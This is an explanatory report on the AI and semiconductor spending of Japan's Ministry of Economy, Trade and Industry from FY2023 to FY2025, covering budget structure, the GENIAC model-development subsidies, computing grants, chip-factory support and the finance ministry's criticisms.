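# Japan's METI budget allocations for AI, 2023 to 2025

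## How METI's budget works and how to count its AI money

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the country's industrial, trade and energy policy. It also pays for much of Japan's work on artificial intelligence: companies that train AI models, the computing power they use, research and factories for advanced chips, and a small AI safety institute. The money comes through several kinds of budget, and METI publishes no single total for it.

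METI's AI budget for fiscal year 2023 (FY2023) can be counted as about ¥15 billion, ¥1,350 billion or ¥2,264 billion, depending on which budget document is used and which lines are added. The Japanese fiscal year runs from April to March. METI's papers number the years by imperial era, so FY2023 is Reiwa 5, FY2024 is Reiwa 6 and FY2025 is Reiwa 7. They give amounts in *oku*, units of ¥100 million, so ten oku make ¥1 billion.

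### From request to enacted budget

Each August, the ministries send the Ministry of Finance their budget requests for the fiscal year that begins the following April. The cabinet approves a draft in late December, and parliament takes it up early in the new year. Verdict reported that the cabinet approved the FY2026 draft on 26 December 2025, with parliament still to debate it.

A figure can change a lot between METI's budget request and the budget itself. In its FY2025 request, *令和７年度 経済産業省関係 概算要求等概要*, the ministry asked for ¥2,359.6 billion in total. For its main investments in AI and chips, it made an "item request", which names a purpose but leaves the amount for later. The document listed ¥11.8 billion for energy-saving chip research but no amounts for the rest. On 24 December 2024, the finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, and the METI minister, Yoji Muto, agreed on ¥332.8 billion for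 next-generation chips, according to Jiji Press in *次世代半導体支援に3328億円 来年度予算案に計上へ* (2024).

The enacted version is in METI's *経済産業省関係 令和７年度当初予算の概要* (2025), dated 31 March 2025. The total fell to ¥2,052.4 billion, and a line for energy-saving AI chips fell from the ¥4.0 billion requested to ¥3.0 billion. The ¥332.8 billion did not change. METI's *参考資料（AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について）* (2026), a compilation from April 2026, still labels the FY2025 lines as draft amounts. Other METI sheets list the same sums as budget, so the label is out of date.

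### Initial budgets, supplementary budgets and funds

Parliament passes the regular budget, called the initial budget, before or around the start of the fiscal year. A supplementary budget follows during the year, usually in November or December from 2023 to 2025. METI's supplementary budget is often larger than its initial one. In FY2023, its initial budget was ¥1,689.6 billion and its supplementary budget was ¥4,510.9 billion.

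METI presents the supplementary budget for one fiscal year and the initial budget for the next as a single package. This is practical because both become available within a few months of each other, but it can lead readers to attribute a sum to the wrong year.

Money that METI puts into funds (*kikin*) is even less tied to a single year. METI pays a lump sum to an agency, usually the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), which may spend it over several years. In FY2023, for example, METI approved up to ¥260 billion for Rapidus, the state-backed company building a factory for 2-nanometre chips. The money came from ¥485.0 billion that METI had put into a NEDO fund through the FY2022 supplementary budget, according to METI's *半導体に関する最近の政策動向について* (2024). Budget papers show how much METI allocated in a year, but not how much companies could draw in that year.

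### Why no line covers AI as a whole

One reason METI's budget does not separate AI from related technologies is policy. An official from METI's commerce and information bureau, in a lecture recorded in JIPDEC's *令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2025), described AI, computing resources and advanced chips as one technological base whose parts have to connect seamlessly. He pointed to the American technology giants, which build their own models, design their own chips and hire manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them.

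The legal form of the budget is not organised by theme either. METI's *令和7年度経済産業省所管 一般会計歳出予算補正(第1号)各目明細書*, the itemised FY2025 supplementary statement for parliament, lists spending by office and type of expense, down to family allowances for staff. It adds ¥1,059.8 billion to the ¥242.4 billion that METI's headquarters already had in the general account. Readers who want spending by theme have to use the summaries.

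Searching those summaries for the word "AI" works badly. METI's *経済産業省関係 令和４年度補正予算・令和５年度当初予算のポイント* lists a new FY2023 line of ¥1.0 billion for "quantum-AI hybrid technology". A year later the line was called "quantum-classical hybrid technology", still at ¥1.0 billion.

METI's summary of its FY2023 supplementary and FY2024 initial budgets (*経済産業省関係 令和５年度補正予算・令和６年度当初予算の概要*) lists ¥1,399.1 billion in the supplementary budget and ¥47.1 billion in the initial one under the heading "realising a digital society and responding to generative AI". Someone who checked only the initial budget would miss about 97% of the money under that heading.

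The ¥1,399.1 billion covers more than AI. Two lines make up ¥1,309.5 billion of it: ¥677.3 billion for the post-5G fund, which supports research on communications systems and chips, and ¥632.2 billion for the advanced chip fund, which subsidises factories. The rest includes ¥30 billion for quantum technology and ¥12.7 billion for digital infrastructure that self-driving vehicles and drones need. The only supplementary line under the heading with AI in its name provides ¥40 billion, less than 3% of the total, for computing resources to develop generative AI.

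The total under this heading includes plenty that has little to do with AI, but it also leaves out some AI money. In the paragraph on computing and AI models, METI refers to a ¥914.7 billion line for supplies of critical goods, part of which pays for AI computing. METI counts that whole line under a different heading, economic security.

### Four rules for reading the entries

The Japanese term *uchisu* after a sum means that the item gets an unspecified part of it. METI marks the ¥914.7 billion this way when it appears under the AI heading. The year before, METI split the corresponding line and showed ¥20 billion for the cloud industry.

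"Part of" figures can also distort government-wide totals. The Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, a list of AI programmes across ministries, puts the FY2025 total at ¥196.9 billion. METI's work on AI models for finance and on better computing resources is listed as "part of ¥161.7 billion". According to a note, the total excludes programmes whose AI share is hard to extract. The arithmetic supports this. The list gives ¥178.0 billion for AI innovation, and entries in that category with definite sums already total ¥67.8 billion, so it cannot include the whole ¥161.7 billion. The government total is therefore not a ceiling on METI's spending.

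**Repeated entries.** METI lists a programme again wherever it serves another policy goal, usually marking the repeat *saikei* ("listed again"). In the FY2023–24 summary, the post-5G fund's ¥677.3 billion appears four times, so adding up every appearance would give ¥2,709.2 billion. Comparing programmes is safer than comparing headings, because METI left repeated items out of the heading totals in that summary but included them in the one for FY2025. A heading's total for a single year can also differ between summaries: the digital heading in the FY2023 initial budget is ¥53.1 billion in the original summary but ¥43.1 billion in the comparison column a year later, under a slightly different title.

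Parliament can authorise METI to make multi-year commitments, which are contracts with payments due in later years. METI's FY2023 initial budget included ¥0.05 billion for regional data centres that year and a commitment of ¥45.5 billion over four years. Either figure can be valid, but a count that includes the full commitment in FY2023 must exclude the payments made under it to avoid double counting.

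**Money from green transition bonds.** According to Japan's finance ministry (MOF), the state issues green transition (GX) bonds against future income from carbon pricing. Some of the proceeds go to chips and AI. The stated link is energy. In its FY2022 sheet for the post-5G fund (*ポスト５G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業*), METI argued that some of the technologies are indispensable if a digital society is also to cut its emissions. GX bonds supplied ¥28.1 billion of the fund's ¥677.3 billion in the FY2023 supplementary budget and ¥150.2 billion of its ¥161.7 billion in the FY2025 initial budget.

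The same yen can therefore count as climate spending in one table and as AI spending in another. In March 2025, METI's table showed ¥683.9 billion of GX spending for FY2025 and had no row for AI. Nine months later, METI's *経済産業省関係 令和８年度当初予算案の概要* (2025) listed ¥332.8 billion for FY2025 in a new row for AI and semiconductors, and ¥504.2 billion for GX. No spending had been cut; the ¥179.7 billion difference in GX spending is exactly the GX money in two chip and AI lines. Another ¥143.3 billion of the AI and chip money was in none of the March table's rows, but METI included it in the grand total and explained it in a footnote.

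### How a telecommunications fund came to carry AI

The post-5G fund began with ¥110.0 billion in the FY2019 supplementary budget. "Post-5G" means the later stage of 5G mobile networks, with very short delays and many devices connected at once. METI expected factories and vehicles to use these networks. Japanese companies had only about 2% of the global mobile base station market in 2022, and METI worried about dependence on foreign suppliers. METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業について* (2024) cites the withdrawal of Nokia and Ericsson from Russia as a warning of what can happen to a country's networks.

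From the outset, the fund could pay for more than base stations. One of its two branches develops communications systems and the other develops advanced chip technology. METI defines a "post-5G system" very broadly to include supercomputers, quantum computers, the chips inside them and the software that connects them. Its diagram places AI foundation models, the large general models on which developers build particular services, in the software layer. METI justifies funding them by arguing that generative AI should become an important function of post-5G systems and make them more capable.

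That is a broad reading of telecommunications, but it let METI use an existing fund to support AI developers through GENIAC, its programme for Japanese model makers. Chips account for much of the fund's growth. The fund received ¥110.0 billion, ¥90.0 billion and ¥110.0 billion in the supplementary budgets for FY2019 to FY2021, then ¥485.0 billion in FY2022 and ¥677.3 billion in FY2023. The last two payments make up nearly four-fifths of the ¥1,472.3 billion total. Since Rapidus draws on the same fund as the AI developers, a large payment into the fund does not necessarily mean large spending on AI models.

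### A chip total with old money in it

Funds also make the money harder to count, because a new total can include money left from earlier years. METI's March 2024 slides, which its Hokkaido bureau posted online, put the chip-related part of the FY2023 supplementary budget at ¥1,986.7 billion: ¥575.4 billion from the economic security fund, ¥765.2 billion from the advanced chip fund, and ¥646.1 billion from the post-5G fund and related sources.

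The second part does not match the budget, which gave the advanced chip fund ¥632.2 billion. According to a note on the slide, the larger figure includes money already in the fund. That old balance is therefore ¥133.0 billion, and subtracting it lowers the total to ¥1,853.7 billion. The higher total may be a fair guide to what METI had available for chips that winter, but it overstates what the FY2023 supplementary budget added by about 7%.

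The slides do narrow down the ¥914.7 billion economic security line. METI assigns ¥575.4 billion of it to chips, their materials and equipment, electronic components and computing resources. That portion is much more relevant to AI than the full line, but the slides give no separate figure for AI computing.

### The lines, budget by budget

The table lists METI's main AI and chip budget lines. The FY2023 and FY2024 initial figures come from the summaries already named. The supplementary figures come from two METI documents, *AI基盤モデル及び先端半導体関連技術開発事業等* for FY2024 and *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業* for FY2025. METI gives all of them as budget amounts, not drafts. The table leaves out quantum technology, self-driving vehicles and the general operating grants of METI's agencies.

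| Budget | Line | ¥ billion | Of which GX | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 initial | Energy-saving AI chips | 3.4 | – | |
| | Next-generation computing | 4.9 | – | |
| | Energy-saving electronics | 2.7 | – | Power chips and chip-making equipment |
| | Chiplet design | 0.5 | – | Several small chips in one package |
| | AI and sensing technology | 3.5 | – | |
| | Regional data centres | 0.05 | – | Plus a ¥45.5 billion commitment over four years |
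| FY2023 supplementary | Post-5G fund | 677.3 | 28.1 | Chips, communications and AI models |
| | Advanced chip fund | 632.2 | – | Factories |
| | Public AI computing | 40.0 | – | |
| | Economic security line | 914.7 | 546.4 | All critical goods |
| FY2024 initial | Energy-saving AI chips | 4.8 | – | |
| | Next-generation computing | 4.8 | – | |
| | Energy-saving electronics | 2.4 | – | |
| | AI and sensing technology | 3.2 | – | |
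| FY2024 supplementary | AI models and chip technology, mainly the post-5G fund | 991.6 | 157.6 | Part of a larger line |
| | Advanced chip fund | 471.4 | – | Factories |
| FY2025 initial | Post-5G fund | 161.7 | 150.2 | |
| | Investment in next-generation chip production | 100.0 | – | Through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) |
| | Shared chip design and production facilities | 31.8 | – | Through a national research institute |
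| | Edge AI chip research | 29.5 | 29.5 | Chips that run AI inside devices |
| | Energy-saving chip research | 9.8 | – | Energy-saving AI chips, computing and electronics |
| FY2025 supplementary | Post-5G fund | 153.7 | 80.2 | |
| | Shared chip design and production facilities | 98.8 | – | Through the same institute |

The FY2023 entries total about ¥1,365 billion without the economic security line, or about ¥1,940 billion with the ¥575.4 billion that METI's slides assign to chips, components and computing. The FY2024 entries total about ¥1,478 billion, and the FY2025 entries total ¥585.3 billion (¥332.8 billion initial and ¥252.5 billion supplementary). Most of the money in each year is for chips.

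The drop in FY2025 is partly due to the timing of the budgets. METI groups the FY2024 supplementary and FY2025 initial budgets into a single package of ¥1,795.8 billion. The next large sum came in the FY2026 initial budget, for which METI's December 2025 draft includes ¥1,239.0 billion for AI and semiconductors.

METI's *経済産業省関係令和６年度補正予算の概要* (2024) lists ¥1,051.4 billion for the post-5G fund and related work in the FY2024 supplementary budget, ¥59.8 billion more than the ¥991.6 billion in the table. The larger figure explicitly covers quantum computers, which the description of the smaller one does not mention, and this may explain some of the difference. The table uses ¥991.6 billion because METI gives that figure specifically for AI models and chip technology, and used it again in its March 2025 summary.

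## Counting the money for AI models and computing power

METI's spending on AI models and the computing power to train them is easiest to count in the FY2023 supplementary budget, the first with large sums for generative AI. METI slides from September 2024 split that money as follows:

| Purpose | ¥ billion | Line in the budget summary | Size of that line, ¥ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI developers (GENIAC) | 29.0 | Post-5G fund | 677.3 |
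| Computing centres run by companies | 116.6 | Economic security line | 914.7 |
| Machines at AIST, a public research institute | 40.0 | Its own line | 40.0 |
| Total | 185.6 | | |

Only ¥40 billion of the total is visible in the budget summary. The other ¥145.6 billion, nearly four-fifths, is inside two budget lines that mostly pay for other things.

METI's *令和５年度補正予算の事業概要（PR資料）* (2023), a set of project sheets, lists ¥116.6 billion for a "cloud programme", ¥437.6 billion for chips and ¥21.2 billion for electronic components. These add up to the ¥575.4 billion that METI's chip slides gave as one sum, so AI computing, funded through the cloud programme, was about a fifth of the total. The sheet for the post-5G fund mentions generative AI models but gives no amount for them.

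The ¥185.6 billion is a little under a tenth of the roughly ¥1,940 billion counted for AI and chips in FY2023.

### How GENIAC pays for AI models

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few Japanese start-ups can afford to buy or rent. When METI designed its support, the country's largest public AI computer could perform 0.8 billion billion calculations per second (0.8 EFLOPS) and had about 3,000 users. METI estimated that developers of the world's leading models had used more than ten times that capacity.

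GENIAC, which began in February 2024, subsidizes computing power for AI developers from the post-5G fund. NEDO invites proposals and selects the developers, who rent computing power from a cloud provider and train their models for about six months. The fund then covers part of the cost, usually a larger share for start-ups and other small companies than for large ones.

| Round | Development period | Recipients | Share covered: small / large companies | Eligible costs |
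|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, main call | February–August 2024 | 7 | Fixed grant / half | Google Cloud |
| 1, extra call | May–August 2024 | 3 | Two-thirds / half | Microsoft Azure |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | 20 | Two-thirds / half | Any cloud provider, data preparation |
| 3 | August 2025–early 2026 | About 23 | Two-thirds / half | Any cloud provider, data preparation |

The figure for round 3 is a subtraction: METI counted 53 projects in the first three rounds together.

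Round 1 was the most generous. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024), the first seven recipients, including the University of Tokyo and the start-up Sakana AI, could use the computing power "virtually for free". That call had a budget of ¥8.45 billion, or about ¥1.2 billion per recipient, while the extra call had ¥1 billion for three recipients.

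In return, METI wanted the developers to publish what they learned, and it gave weight to this when choosing recipients because round 1 was meant to build basic skills in Japan. METI later reported that more than 300 people had gained experience developing a model. It also reported that one recipient had trained a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, and that this model had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. Another recipient built a speech model that METI ranked first in the world for generating Japanese speech.

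These results come from METI's own summary, which does not name the tests behind them. The comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, covers only Japanese. It suggests that Japanese teams could compete in their own language at the time, but it is little evidence of whether they kept up afterwards. The number of people trained may be a better measure, since METI aimed to develop skills.

In round 2, METI moved from general language models towards models for particular industries. The 20 recipients included Turing, which was working on self-driving cars; SyntheticGestalt, which was modelling molecules for drug discovery; and AiHUB, which was building a video generator for anime studios. According to METI (2025), 19 companies presented their results in June 2025. That count may exclude the one public research institute among the recipients.

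At the opening event for round 3, described by METI (2025), the business software company Sansan presented a model for reading documents. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced round 4 in June 2026, with recipients including Sakana AI, the telecom company KDDI and the online marketplace Mercari.

GENIAC's ¥29 billion pays for data as well as computing power. METI commissioned six projects to collect material that developers cannot find on the internet, such as call-centre conversations, medical images and recordings of robot movements.

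The ¥29 billion may also leave out round 1. By December 2024, METI put the post-5G fund's calls for generative AI models and related studies at ¥38.1 billion. The difference of ¥9.1 billion is close to round 1's budget of ¥9.45 billion. NEDO opened the first call on 10 November 2023, before parliament passed the supplementary budget, so METI probably paid for round 1 with money already in the fund. METI's table does not list the source.

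### The prize contest

In 2025, METI added the GENIAC-PRIZE, a contest for AI applications. METI's *生成 AI の利活用促進「GENIAC-PRIZE」開始について* (2025) put the prize money at about ¥800 million. Companies could enter AI agents for manufacturing or customer support, tools that help officials examine patents, or ways to find and reduce the risks of generative AI.

For the safety theme, entrants had to identify a risk and propose a countermeasure, and the judges considered whether the evaluation method was sound. According to METI, NTT West won with a system that protects the authenticity of voice recordings and other content. NTT Docomo Business came second with a filter for harmful output in Japanese, and the security company Trend Micro came third with protection against AI agents that misuse software tools.

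METI divided the prize money into pots of ¥350 million, ¥220 million and ¥210 million. Even the largest would be less than 0.2% of the ¥185.6 billion. The 2026 contest has no safety theme and offers about ¥630 million for two others: labour shortages in essential services, and training for students.

### Who received the computing subsidies

The ¥116.6 billion from the economic security fund supports companies that build AI computing centres in Japan and rent out the capacity. By September 2024, METI had approved six plans:

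| Recipient | Maximum grant, ¥ billion |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.10 |
| SoftBank | 42.10 |
| KDDI | 10.24 |
| Highreso and its Kagawa subsidiary | 7.70 |
| Rutilea and AI Fukushima | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 |
| Total | 114.63 |

METI had committed about 98% of the money, and four-fifths of it went to Sakura Internet and SoftBank. The press article *Japan's GenAI boost* (Chiang and Chen) reported that METI awarded five companies ¥72.5 billion in subsidies in April 2024. That figure is the table's total without SoftBank, and the ¥116.6 billion already covers it.

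METI lists only the maximum grant for each plan. Without the full cost of the investments, readers cannot work out what share the state paid or how much private money the subsidies attracted.

In November 2023, METI set a target of 60 EFLOPS of computing capacity for AI by March 2028, up from an estimated 2 to 3 EFLOPS, according to Jiji Press' *生成AI開発能力30倍に 27年度末、初の目標設定* (2023). The subsidised companies, including those funded by the FY2022 supplementary budget, had installed about 7.5 EFLOPS by December 2024 and 9.8 EFLOPS by March 2025. SoftBank alone plans to reach 25.7 EFLOPS.

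METI also counts machines at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) towards the target. AIST has run a shared AI computer called ABCI since 2018, and earlier supplementary budgets had provided about ¥7 billion for it. AIST used the ¥40 billion from FY2023 to raise ABCI's capacity from 0.8 to 6.22 EFLOPS, and opened the new version, ABCI 3.0, to users in January 2025. Public research institutes and start-ups have priority, and AIST reserves some capacity for developers outside the big cities.

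Together, the companies and AIST had about 16 EFLOPS in March 2025, just over a quarter of the 60 EFLOPS target, with three years to go. In November 2025, METI still expected to reach the target.

A computer's speed depends on the type of calculation, so totals for computing power from different sources are comparable only if they use the same measure. For example, METI planned the AIST upgrade at 4.25 EFLOPS but noted that the same machine could reach 8.5 EFLOPS on generative AI.

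### What FY2024 and FY2025 added

For the next two years, METI's documents show what was new but rarely how much it cost.

METI's FY2024 request included ¥0.37 billion for a programme that would support AI developers, reducing their number in stages until only those able to compete globally remained. The programme is not among the main items in the enacted budget summary. Over its first three rounds, GENIAC instead supported more recipients each time and more specialised models.

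The FY2024 initial budget also funded research on generative AI models for the physical world. A Cabinet Office list gives the amount as "part of ¥65 billion", but ¥65 billion is AIST's entire operating grant, so the figure doesn't show how much the research cost. The same list includes two METI budget lines of ¥4.8 billion each under AI computing. These fund research on chips and future computers, and don't provide computing power that developers can use now.

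The FY2024 and FY2025 budgets do not allow a total comparable to the ¥185.6 billion for FY2023. METI combined funding for AI models and chips in the FY2024 supplementary budget, and it gave no separate amount for its work on finance models and computing resources in FY2025.

There is no sign of a second large round of computing subsidies in this period. In November 2025, METI still named only the FY2022 and FY2023 supplementary budgets as funding sources for that programme.

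The clearest change was the move towards robots. METI wants companies to pool data on how robots move and use it to train shared models. Businesses would adapt these models to their own machines and add new data to the pool. The AI Robot Association, an industry body, is collecting the first data with GENIAC money. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) extended the programme to models that directly control vehicles, drones and ships, through two projects lasting up to three years.

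### From many small grants to one large one

METI's FY2026 budget includes ¥387.3 billion for a multimodal model, which can work with images, sound and other data as well as text. This is more than twice what METI allocated to AI models and computing together in the FY2023 supplementary budget, and over 13 times the ¥29 billion for GENIAC.

On 30 June 2026, METI chose a group led by SoftBank to develop the model. According to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*, the core members of the new company, Noetora, are SoftBank, Sony Group, NEC and Honda. The company will work with AIST on technology for robots and other autonomous machines. Noetora and other organisations will receive about ¥390 billion in FY2026, and government support could reach ¥1 trillion over five years.

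The ¥1 trillion is an expected total, and most of it depends on future budgets. It may overlap with the prime minister's December 2025 pledge to invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI across the government, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

### Is it a lot of money?

The Cabinet Office argues that Japan spends very little on AI. In a March 2026 presentation, Saito (齊藤, 2026), in *AISIへの期待*, an official in its AI policy office, described both government and private investment as remarkably low and compared them with those of other countries:

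| Country | Government, 2019–2023, $ billion | Private, 2024, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 329 | 109.08 |
| China | 133 | 9.29 |
| United Kingdom | 26 | 4.52 |
| South Korea | 10 | 1.33 |
| Japan | 10 | 0.93 |

The private figures, from Stanford University's AI Index Report 2025, show American investment at more than 100 times Japan's. The American economy is only about seven times as large, so a wide gap remains after allowing for size. However, the index counts money that investors put into AI companies and omits what large companies such as NTT or Toyota spend on AI internally, which may make Japan look weaker than it is.

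The government figures are much less reliable. Saito's main source is AIPRM, a company that sells tools for writing AI prompts. Its figure for the United States works out at about $66 billion a year, which is closer in scale to private investment than to a research budget. Its figure for Japan, $10 billion over five years, is also suspicious. That is well over ¥200 billion a year, more than the ¥196.9 billion in the Japanese government's own AI list for FY2025. AIPRM may be counting something broader than government spending. The period also ends in 2023, before METI could spend most of the ¥185.6 billion.

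METI's ¥185.6 billion is roughly $1.2 billion at about ¥150 to the dollar, more than the $0.93 billion that private investors put into Japanese AI companies in 2024. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the state was a major source of money for Japanese AI.

The ¥29 billion for GENIAC looks too small if Japan's goal is to build general models that rival the best American ones. American private investment in AI in 2024 was more than 500 times that amount, and a developer cannot make up the difference with six months of subsidised computing. Some of the money also went to American companies, because round 1 recipients spent their grants on Google and Microsoft cloud services.

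METI officials partly accept this. Terakawa (寺川, 2026) argued in *令和 8 年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* that specialised models are currently the realistic choice for companies' core work. He said that success in robotics also depends on hardware, safety and maintenance, where Japan has long experience. On this view, Japan can do well without the best general model because its factories and hospitals hold data that foreign developers lack.

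METI also has reasons to fund Japanese models that are not the best in the world. According to METI, an official named Watanabe said at the opening of GENIAC's third round that Japan had to strengthen its ability to develop AI as well as use it. The ministry worries about security and about the country's deficit in digital services, which rose from ¥5.4 trillion in 2023 to ¥6.7 trillion in 2024. This argument explains the multimodal model better than Terakawa's case for specialised models does.

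Saito instead advises getting people and companies to use AI first and letting that demand drive development. In the 2024 survey he cited, only 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States. More money for models would do little to raise use, although GENIAC's later rounds and its prize contest are aimed at practical applications.

The role of private money is less disputed. In October 2024, a government expert panel on data centres concluded that companies should generally lead, while the state sets a direction and shares some of the work. The prime minister's pledge takes the same approach. It is meant to make investment more predictable, and she asked companies to invest in response. So far, METI's figures cover the grants but not the private investment that followed.

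## Counting the chip subsidies and judging their size

Most of the money that METI reports for AI and semiconductors goes to chips. In a February 2025 lecture that JIPDEC recorded, a METI official put the commerce and information bureau's digital budget at about ¥2 trillion across the FY2024 supplementary and FY2025 initial budgets, with more than nine-tenths of it for chips. The official named batteries, digital infrastructure and training among the other items, but not AI models, so METI had probably counted GENIAC under chips.

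### Why METI says AI needs Japanese chips

In October 2024, METI argued that AI services compete on capability and low electricity use, and that both depend on chips. It cited the iPhone, where the 2023 model's chip uses about a fortieth of the electricity that the 2011 model's chip used for the same calculation. METI wants AI developers and chip makers to design their products together in Japan, and warned that Japanese industries from farming to finance could otherwise fall behind. In March 2026, Terakawa (寺川) argued that AI use also increases demand for chips, because factories and hospitals that use AI produce data, the data improve the models, and better services need more computing power.

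This explains why Japan needs efficient chips, but not why it has to make them. The American companies that METI cites as examples have TSMC manufacture their chips. METI's argument about security of supply is stronger. According to finance ministry reference slides from November 2024, only Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and Ireland make the most advanced logic chips, the kind used in AI and data centres, and Taiwan makes about 60% of them.

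Some of the subsidised factories have little to do with AI. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto makes 12- to 28-nanometre chips, mainly for Japanese customers, and Kioxia makes flash memory for phones and memory cards as well as data centres. Rapidus's 2-nanometre chips and Micron's newer memory are much more closely linked to AI.

### Grants, research contracts and shares

METI supports chip makers in three main ways. It gives factory grants from the advanced chip fund to companies, which must then keep producing for at least ten years. It also awards research contracts from the post-5G fund, which cover all of Rapidus's approved research costs. Since 2025, it has also been able to buy shares in a chip maker through IPA, its information technology agency.

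| Route | Recipient | Maximum, ¥ billion | What the state pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants | TSMC, two plants in Kumamoto | 1,208.0 | Up to half of eligible costs |
| | Kioxia, two plans in Mie and Iwate | 242.9 | About a third |
| | Micron, two plans in Hiroshima | 213.5 | About a third |
| Research contracts | Rapidus, by early 2025 | 920.0 | All approved costs |
| Shares through IPA | Rapidus, FY2025 budget | 100.0 | Buys part of the company |

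TSMC and Rapidus account for 83% of the total. The table leaves out the economic security fund's grants for older types of chips, equipment and materials. METI had approved 23 plans for these grants by December 2024, worth up to about ¥418.5 billion.

The state's share of TSMC's costs depends on the exchange rate because the company gives those costs in dollars. The first plant costs about $8.6 billion. The ¥476 billion grant is half of that at ¥111 to the dollar, but about 41% at ¥135.

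Rapidus gets much better terms than some other chip makers in the same fund. Samsung and Micron have to pay half the cost of their research projects, while Rapidus, like NEC and other companies with research contracts, pays nothing. In exchange, NEDO owns the assets bought with the money, including the factory in Hokkaido. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the government plans to transfer the factory to Rapidus in return for shares. The spending on Rapidus that is counted as research therefore includes a building and machines that the company will later use for production.

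### The ¥10 trillion framework

In November 2024, the cabinet announced the AI and chip framework, which promises more than ¥10 trillion of public support by FY2030. About ¥6 trillion is for grants and research contracts, and at least ¥4 trillion is for financial support, such as buying shares and guaranteeing loans.

The two parts of the ¥10 trillion expose taxpayers to different losses, so the total is not a forecast of what they will lose. A grant costs the state its full amount, but a loan guarantee costs money only if the borrower defaults, and shares may bring a return.

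Parliament passed the necessary legal changes in 2025. According to METI's outline of the bill, they did three main things:

- IPA can invest in a chip maker that METI selects through an open call, give it facilities in return for shares, and guarantee its debts.
- IPA can also guarantee loans for companies that install powerful computing equipment, which could help AI data centres.
- A new account within the energy budget keeps the chip and AI money separate.

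The account gets its income from the state's investment account, the energy budget (including green transition bonds), and money that METI's funds return to the treasury. Because chip makers may need large sums at once, the state can also issue bonds and repay them from the investment account.

The FY2025 initial budget, for example, included ¥332.8 billion for AI and chips. METI's income estimate for the account attributes ¥143.3 billion of this to the investment account. This equals the sum of the ¥100 billion for IPA's investment, the ¥31.8 billion for shared design and production facilities, and the ¥11.5 billion of post-5G money that did not come from green transition bonds.

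The government expects the framework to lead to more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years and about ¥160 trillion in wider economic effects. METI estimated both figures by scaling up the effects of projects it had already supported. This assumes that future projects will do as well as the early ones, which include TSMC's plants.

The ¥160 trillion is also a total economic effect, which is larger than the addition to GDP because it counts suppliers' sales as well as the finished product, and so counts some value twice. A regional bank group estimated that chip investment in Kumamoto would have a total effect of ¥11.2 trillion over ten years but add only ¥5.6 trillion to regional GDP. If that ratio held nationally, the ¥160 trillion would correspond to about ¥80 trillion of GDP, before subtracting what the same workers and money would have produced elsewhere.

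Another target is to raise the chip-related sales of companies producing in Japan from about ¥5 trillion in 2020 to ¥15 trillion in 2030. The world market was about ¥50 trillion in 2020, and forecasters later expected it to reach about ¥151 trillion by 2030, according to *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), a policy paper from JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association. On those figures, meeting the target would keep Japan's share at about 10%. But JEITA expects the market to reach the 2030 figure as early as 2026, so Japan could meet its target and still lose market share. The government now seems to be planning a new target of ¥40 trillion by 2040.

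### The finance ministry's objections

The finance ministry began questioning the spending before the framework existed. In April 2024, it told its advisory council that Japan had allocated about ¥3.9 trillion to chips in three years of supplementary budgets. That was 0.71% of GDP, against 0.21% in the United States and 0.41% in Germany, according to Jiji Press' *半導体支援、効果検証を GDP比で日本突出* (2024). The ministry warned that the total would keep growing if the government continued to treat chip aid as an emergency measure. Council members asked for stable financing and a strict assessment of the results.

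The council returned to the subject on 1 November 2024, three weeks before the cabinet announced the framework. Jiji Press reported that the council wanted a medium-term strategy instead of ad hoc payments into funds, and wanted outside experts to check the results.

The finance ministry's slides for that meeting explain the objections. The state borrows most of the money, pays it into funds all at once, and then pays interest on it before companies use it. The ministry proposed multi-year commitments instead, with METI requesting the money year by year. It thought this would suit the advanced chip fund particularly well, because METI already sets a yearly limit for each factory grant.

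Supervision also varied. Outside experts reviewed post-5G projects at set stages and could recommend changes, and METI published the results for Rapidus. Factory grants required only yearly progress reports, with no outside evaluation after approval. This gap is serious because TSMC's grants alone are larger than Rapidus's research contracts.

The ministry also wanted METI to rely less on grants once companies were ready for mass production. Grants give the state little control and no financial return, whereas owning shares would let it influence a company and share in its profits. Companies may have to repay some post-5G money if their projects make a profit, but the two funds that support factories have no such rule.

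METI had already argued in October that Japan would lose factories to other countries if it cut its support. It said other governments were spending heavily and foreign companies were asking about large investments in Japan. It pointed to Kyushu, the region around Kumamoto, where manufacturers' investment rose by 80.3% in FY2023 after TSMC decided to build there. METI also agreed that support should be planned over several years.

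The investment in Kyushu is good evidence that the subsidies attracted factories, but it does not show that the subsidies were worth their cost or that TSMC would have refused to come for less. The council wanted independent checks for this reason.

### Does Japan really spend more than the United States?

The ¥3.9 trillion is the money that METI paid into three funds from FY2021 to FY2023:

| Fund | ¥ billion |
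|---|---|
| Advanced chip fund | 1,699.2 |
| Post-5G fund | 1,240.6 |
| Economic security fund | 991.0 |
| Total | 3,930.8 |

The total includes some non-chip spending, such as the ¥116.6 billion for AI computing centres. Removing that ¥116.6 billion would lower Japan's figure only from 0.71% to about 0.69% of GDP.

A larger problem is that the American figure omits a tax credit. The figure matches the $52.7 billion (¥7.1 trillion at METI's conversion) of direct support in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. The law also lets companies deduct 25% of their investment from their taxes. METI estimates this at another ¥6.9 trillion, assuming that every applicant receives the full 25%. With the tax credit, American support rises to about 0.41% of GDP.

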